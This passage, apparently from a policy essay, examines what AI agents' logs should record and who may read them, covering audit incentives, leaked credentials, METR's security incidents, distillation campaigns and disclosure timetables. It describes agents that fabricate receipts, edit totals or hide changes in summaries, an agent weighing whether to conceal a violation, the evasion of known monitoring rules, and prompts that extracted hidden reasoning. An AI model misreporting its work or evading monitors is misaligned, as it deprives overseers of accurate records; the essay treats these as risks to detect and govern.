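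Sampling can't recover entries that nobody stored, so the law or a contract should specify the minimum record in advance. For the travel agency, this would include the customer's request, each tool call and reply, the passenger's name or a consistent pseudonym, and the outcome. The rule should also specify how long the agency keeps the entries and treat an unexplained gap as evidence against the agency. If someone outside the agency holds hashes of the entries, the agency can't secretly rewrite the entries later.

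Some evidence suggests that fixed reporting works. *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance* (Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton, 2026) examines a programme that made polluting plants report electronically and checked their reports automatically. The reports became more complete and the plants discharged less pollution, but the number of reported violations rose. A regulator that judged the programme by that number alone would have thought it a failure. Similarly, an agency's reported mistakes may well rise in the first year of proper logging, and its customers should not take this as proof that the agent has got worse.

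Companies also need a reason to report their own mistakes. Gans and Holden show that a lower fine for confessing can conflict with deterrence. In the invented example, with a 50% audit rate, an agent that hides its violation loses 10 points in hiding it and an average of 10 more in penalties. It would confess only if the fine for confessing were below 20, but any fine below 30 would leave the violation profitable. If nobody could erase the record, an agent that stayed silent would lose an average of 50 points, so a fine of 40 would both encourage it to confess and make the violation a net loss.

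Honest mistakes are easier to handle. Nobody profits from them, so a regulator can promise leniency without encouraging more. A travel agency could report that its agent had cancelled the wrong flights, refund the passengers and avoid a further penalty, as long as it had kept the record and reported promptly. An employee who reports a missing log should be protected from dismissal, since nobody outside the company may know that the log existed.

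Developers can give agents the same kind of protection by rewarding them for stopping and saying what went wrong. Neely describes a test for this. The tester removes one receipt from a folder of expenses and asks the agent to match every expense to a receipt without changing any records. The agent passes if it names the missing receipt and fails if it creates a new one, edits a total or leaves a change out of its summary. The tester repeats this with fresh folders, because one honest run proves little. A travel agency could run the same test with a booking in a colleague's name, and the agent would pass if it reported that it couldn't find Ana's ticket.

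## What attackers and competitors can learn from logs

A thief who got hold of Tom's log would need only the access token in entry 7. If the token still worked, the thief could use it to open every booking the agency had sold. A rival developer would have little use for Tom's run alone, but it could train a model on a hundred thousand runs like it. The agency therefore has to protect its customers by removing a few dangerous lines from every copy, and protect the developer from imitators by limiting how many complete transcripts any one reader can collect.

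### What helps an attacker

Agents need passwords and tokens to do their work, and these end up in the log when an agent sends them with a call or reads them in a file. A log can also show how a company has arranged its systems, including which server holds customer records and which programs can reach it. Some entries show flaws that nobody has fixed. Tom's log shows that the agent will act on a booking reference in an email without checking whose it is, and anyone who knew this could try to mislead it.

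In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the equipment, as long as the key stayed secret. By that standard, the agency's main mistake was giving its agent a token that opened every booking. If the token had opened only Ana's booking and expired within minutes, a stolen log would have been much less dangerous.

A company's monitoring rules are harder to protect this way, because someone who knows what a monitor looks for can avoid doing it. In October 2026, METR announced that outside testers had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. A company has good reason to keep the details of such a test private until it has fixed what it can.

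Working passwords have recently turned up in agents' transcripts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. DeepSeek picked out users of programming agents. One forwarded session contained working credentials for a Russian government database. In another, an engineer had exposed credentials from several large Chinese companies.

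Nobody had to break into anything to get these credentials. The engineer thought they were going only to Moonshot's model. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions contained secrets, so the case is evidence that this happens but not of how often.

### METR's two security incidents

Every reader with a copy of the logs is another target. Suppose each reader has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, and the breaches are unrelated. With n readers:

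> chance of at least one breach = 1 − 0.98^n

That makes the chance of a breach in a given year 18% with ten readers and 64% with fifty. If each of the ten held a different tenth of the logs, the chance of a breach would still be 18%, but the average share of the logs exposed in a year would fall from 18% to 2%. Giving readers only the logs they need therefore reduces exposure, even when all the readers are trustworthy.

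In August, METR (2026), which holds confidential material from several developers, described two attacks on its own systems. In March, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server. A fault in software written with AI had silently turned off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching newly registered websites, perhaps in certificate logs, which bots read constantly.

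The attacker took a key to publicly available models and spent about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was used to heavy traffic from its tests, and it received no bill that could have alerted it because the developer had given it the credits for free.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to help probe its public systems and tried to trick its staff. At about the same time, METR's public website for reading transcripts had a flaw that could have let a visitor read unpublished ones. The website's database was supposed to contain only material from non-sensitive models, but METR had accidentally put some sensitive transcripts there.

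The attackers tried that part of the website in passing. METR found no sign that the attackers discovered the flaw and believes they read nothing private. An independent security researcher discovered the flaw and reported it privately, and METR paid a bounty.

| METR's category | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Public transcripts and test results | Already open to everyone |
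| Generic model access | Unpublished results from public models; keys to those models | An attacker stole and used a key |
| Sensitive model access | Outputs of private models; hidden chains of thought | The flaw made some outputs reachable, but METR believes the attackers did not read them |
| Highly sensitive information | Model architecture, training methods, release dates, internal incidents | METR believes the attackers did not reach any |

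METR (2026) published its rules for confidential information in February, a month before the first incident. The rules sort information into six levels. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. METR also warns staff against telling outsiders that it doesn't have access to a particular model, since ruling some models out helps people guess which ones it does have.

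This separation limited the damage in March, because the researcher had no access to sensitive models and so no keys to them. It helped less in May, when the sensitive transcripts were in the wrong database. METR now runs its public websites on separate systems from its internal ones. Anyone who publishes agent logs should do the same, since the flaw at METR was in a tool built to let the public read transcripts.

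In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) consider other protections, such as auditors' accounts that expire automatically. They conclude that developers can probably manage the risks of giving evaluators more access, but point out that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry one developer's know-how to another.

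### Training one model on another's transcripts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Competitors can also use it to copy abilities that would have taken them much more time and money to develop on their own.

In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *s1* that a model can improve at mathematics by training on only 1,000 examples of another model's reasoning. They chose the questions from a collection of about 59,000 and had a Google model write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then trained an existing Alibaba model on these examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Its score on a 30-question mathematics contest rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they also made it reason for longer. The model had already learned a lot of mathematics,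 so the examples probably taught it mainly to use what it knew.

An agent's transcript can be more useful than a worked answer because it shows each decision with its result. A model trained on many transcripts can learn which tool to call, how to respond to an error and when to try something else. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Xiaomi also used transcripts to reconstruct the programming environments where the work took place.

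Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the first detailed accusations in February. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaigns concentrated on programming, tool use and the reasoning of agents. In September Anthropic accused seven companies and gave figures for five:

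| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train three versions of its Qwen models. It also alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and services that people used to reach Claude. MiniMax allegedly got transcripts by setting up such a service itself through a shell company.

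On 8 September three US agencies made similar accusations in a joint advisory. It named six companies, which had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Four of the companies did not immediately respond to the ABC News reporter. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not responded when TechInformed published its article.

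China's commerce ministry also denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, made a similar point about distillation to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. He thought the accusations were meant to hold back China's technology. Fortune (2026) also objected that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit.

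That settlement is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't bear on whether the copying happened. Anthropic's account is detailed, and the company could observe the traffic directly. But Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China, which the accusations help justify, and outsiders can't check its evidence. The number of exchanges indicates how much material the companies may have collected, but it doesn't measure how much their models improved. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to tidy up reasoning it had already collected.

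### Why developers hide the reasoning

When OpenAI began hiding its models' raw chains of thought in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which would be harder if it had to train the model to reason politely for users. Anthropic says Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training.

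Hiding the reasoning has not fully worked. According to Anthropic, one lab tested more than 12,000 requests designed to extract it. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. So a determined competitor may obtain some of the reasoning, while the travel agency, which has to explain a cancelled flight, gets only a summary.

Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the sale of conversations may also be harder to stop than direct copying. If the agency published a million complete transcripts, competitors would no longer need fraudulent accounts or middlemen to get them. That is a good reason not to publish raw reasoning in bulk, especially since a thousand well-chosen examples made a difference in 2025.

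The risk that competitors will learn from logs is a poor reason to refuse Tom the few sentences in entries 6 and 9, because those sentences would add almost nothing to what a competitor could get by using the agent itself. Auditors need thousands of transcripts, but they can read them in a controlled room. The developer's instructions in entry 1 need separate treatment, because a competitor could copy them from a single log.

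### What secrecy also protects

Companies can use security as an excuse to hide their mistakes. In their discussion of security risks, Charnock and colleagues include reputational damage from "concerning model behaviours" becoming public. Customers are better off knowing that an agent behaves badly, even if the developer worries about its reputation. A company that removes something from a log for security reasons should have to explain to an independent reader how an attacker could use what it removed.

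Secrecy can also keep people from protecting themselves. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, the engineer whose session contained working credentials needed to replace them. Moonshot would have known where it had sent the session but would have had an obvious reason to keep quiet, and Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers.

Anthropic's September report shows how a company can share information with the people who can act on it. After investigating a network of deceptive dating apps, Anthropic published web addresses the operators used so that other companies could look for them. It sent Apple and Google details of how the apps had avoided detection in their app stores, since only those two companies could fix the problem.

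But attackers read what defenders publish. The report describes criminals who appeared to study bug bounty submissions before attacking particular companies. Others rush to exploit a flaw after the software's maker releases a fix but before everyone has installed it. Publishing a flaw immediately can therefore put people at risk, but other companies may repeat the mistake if it is never published.

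### Ninety days

Software security has a compromise called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that can fix it, then publishes the details after a set period. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days. If the company releases a fix in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing so that people can install the fix. If not, the team publishes at the deadline, although it may allow two extra weeks for a fix that is nearly ready. The deadline is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using.

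Without a disclosure deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it. In 2025, Project Zero also began naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while keeping the technical details private. This alerts users to the problem without showing attackers how to exploit it.

The researcher who found the flaw in METR's transcript website reported it privately, and METR took the affected part offline. METR published an account of what had gone wrong about four months after the attacks began. Before publishing, it showed the account to several AI companies and made minor wording changes after their comments.

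A travel agency could use a similar timetable:

| When | What the agency would do |
|---|---|
| Same day | Cancel the token and give Tom the entries he needs to recover his fare |
| Within a week | Tell the developer, which can warn other agencies, and announce that the agent has cancelled wrong flights |
| Within 90 days | Add a check that compares the passenger's name with the customer's |
| After 90 days, or 30 days after an earlier fix | Publish the relevant entries with pseudonyms |

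The extra 30 days may be unnecessary when one company runs the agent on its own servers, because it can install the fix for everyone at once. They matter more if customers have downloaded the agent and have to update it themselves.

Faults in a model can be harder to fix than faults in ordinary software. The developer might retrain the model and still not be able to promise that it will never confuse two passengers again. In the meantime, the agency can have ordinary software block any cancellation where the names don't match, or it can stop the agent from cancelling flights at all. A deadline would force the agency to do one of these rather than leave the fault in place while the developer works on a better model.

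### What stays sensitive

Some parts of a log become safe to release much sooner than others:

| Content | When it becomes less sensitive | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and tokens | As soon as the company cancels them | Remove them anyway, since they explain nothing |
| A flaw in the software | After a fix and time to install it | Publish on a fixed schedule |
| The layout of internal systems | When the company rebuilds them, perhaps years later | Describe it in general terms |
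| The rules of a monitor | When the company replaces them, unless the new rules are similar | Show them to auditors |
| The developer's instructions | When a newer version replaces them | Show them to investigators now and publish them later |
| Raw reasoning in bulk | When competitors' models are as good | Release extracts now and larger collections later |
| Instructions for making a weapon | Perhaps never | Keep them out of published logs |

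How long raw reasoning stays valuable is unclear. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that competitors prefer the newest material. But Alibaba's campaign from May to July targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, even though Opus 4.8 was available in June. A delay in releasing raw reasoning that lasts only until the next model comes out would therefore probably be too short.

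A one-year wait might be reasonable for large collections, or less if the developer stops offering the model. The developer could ask an independent reader for more time, but it should have to identify what a competitor could still learn. A general claim that the transcripts are trade secrets would not be enough, because the developer could make it about every transcript it has stored.
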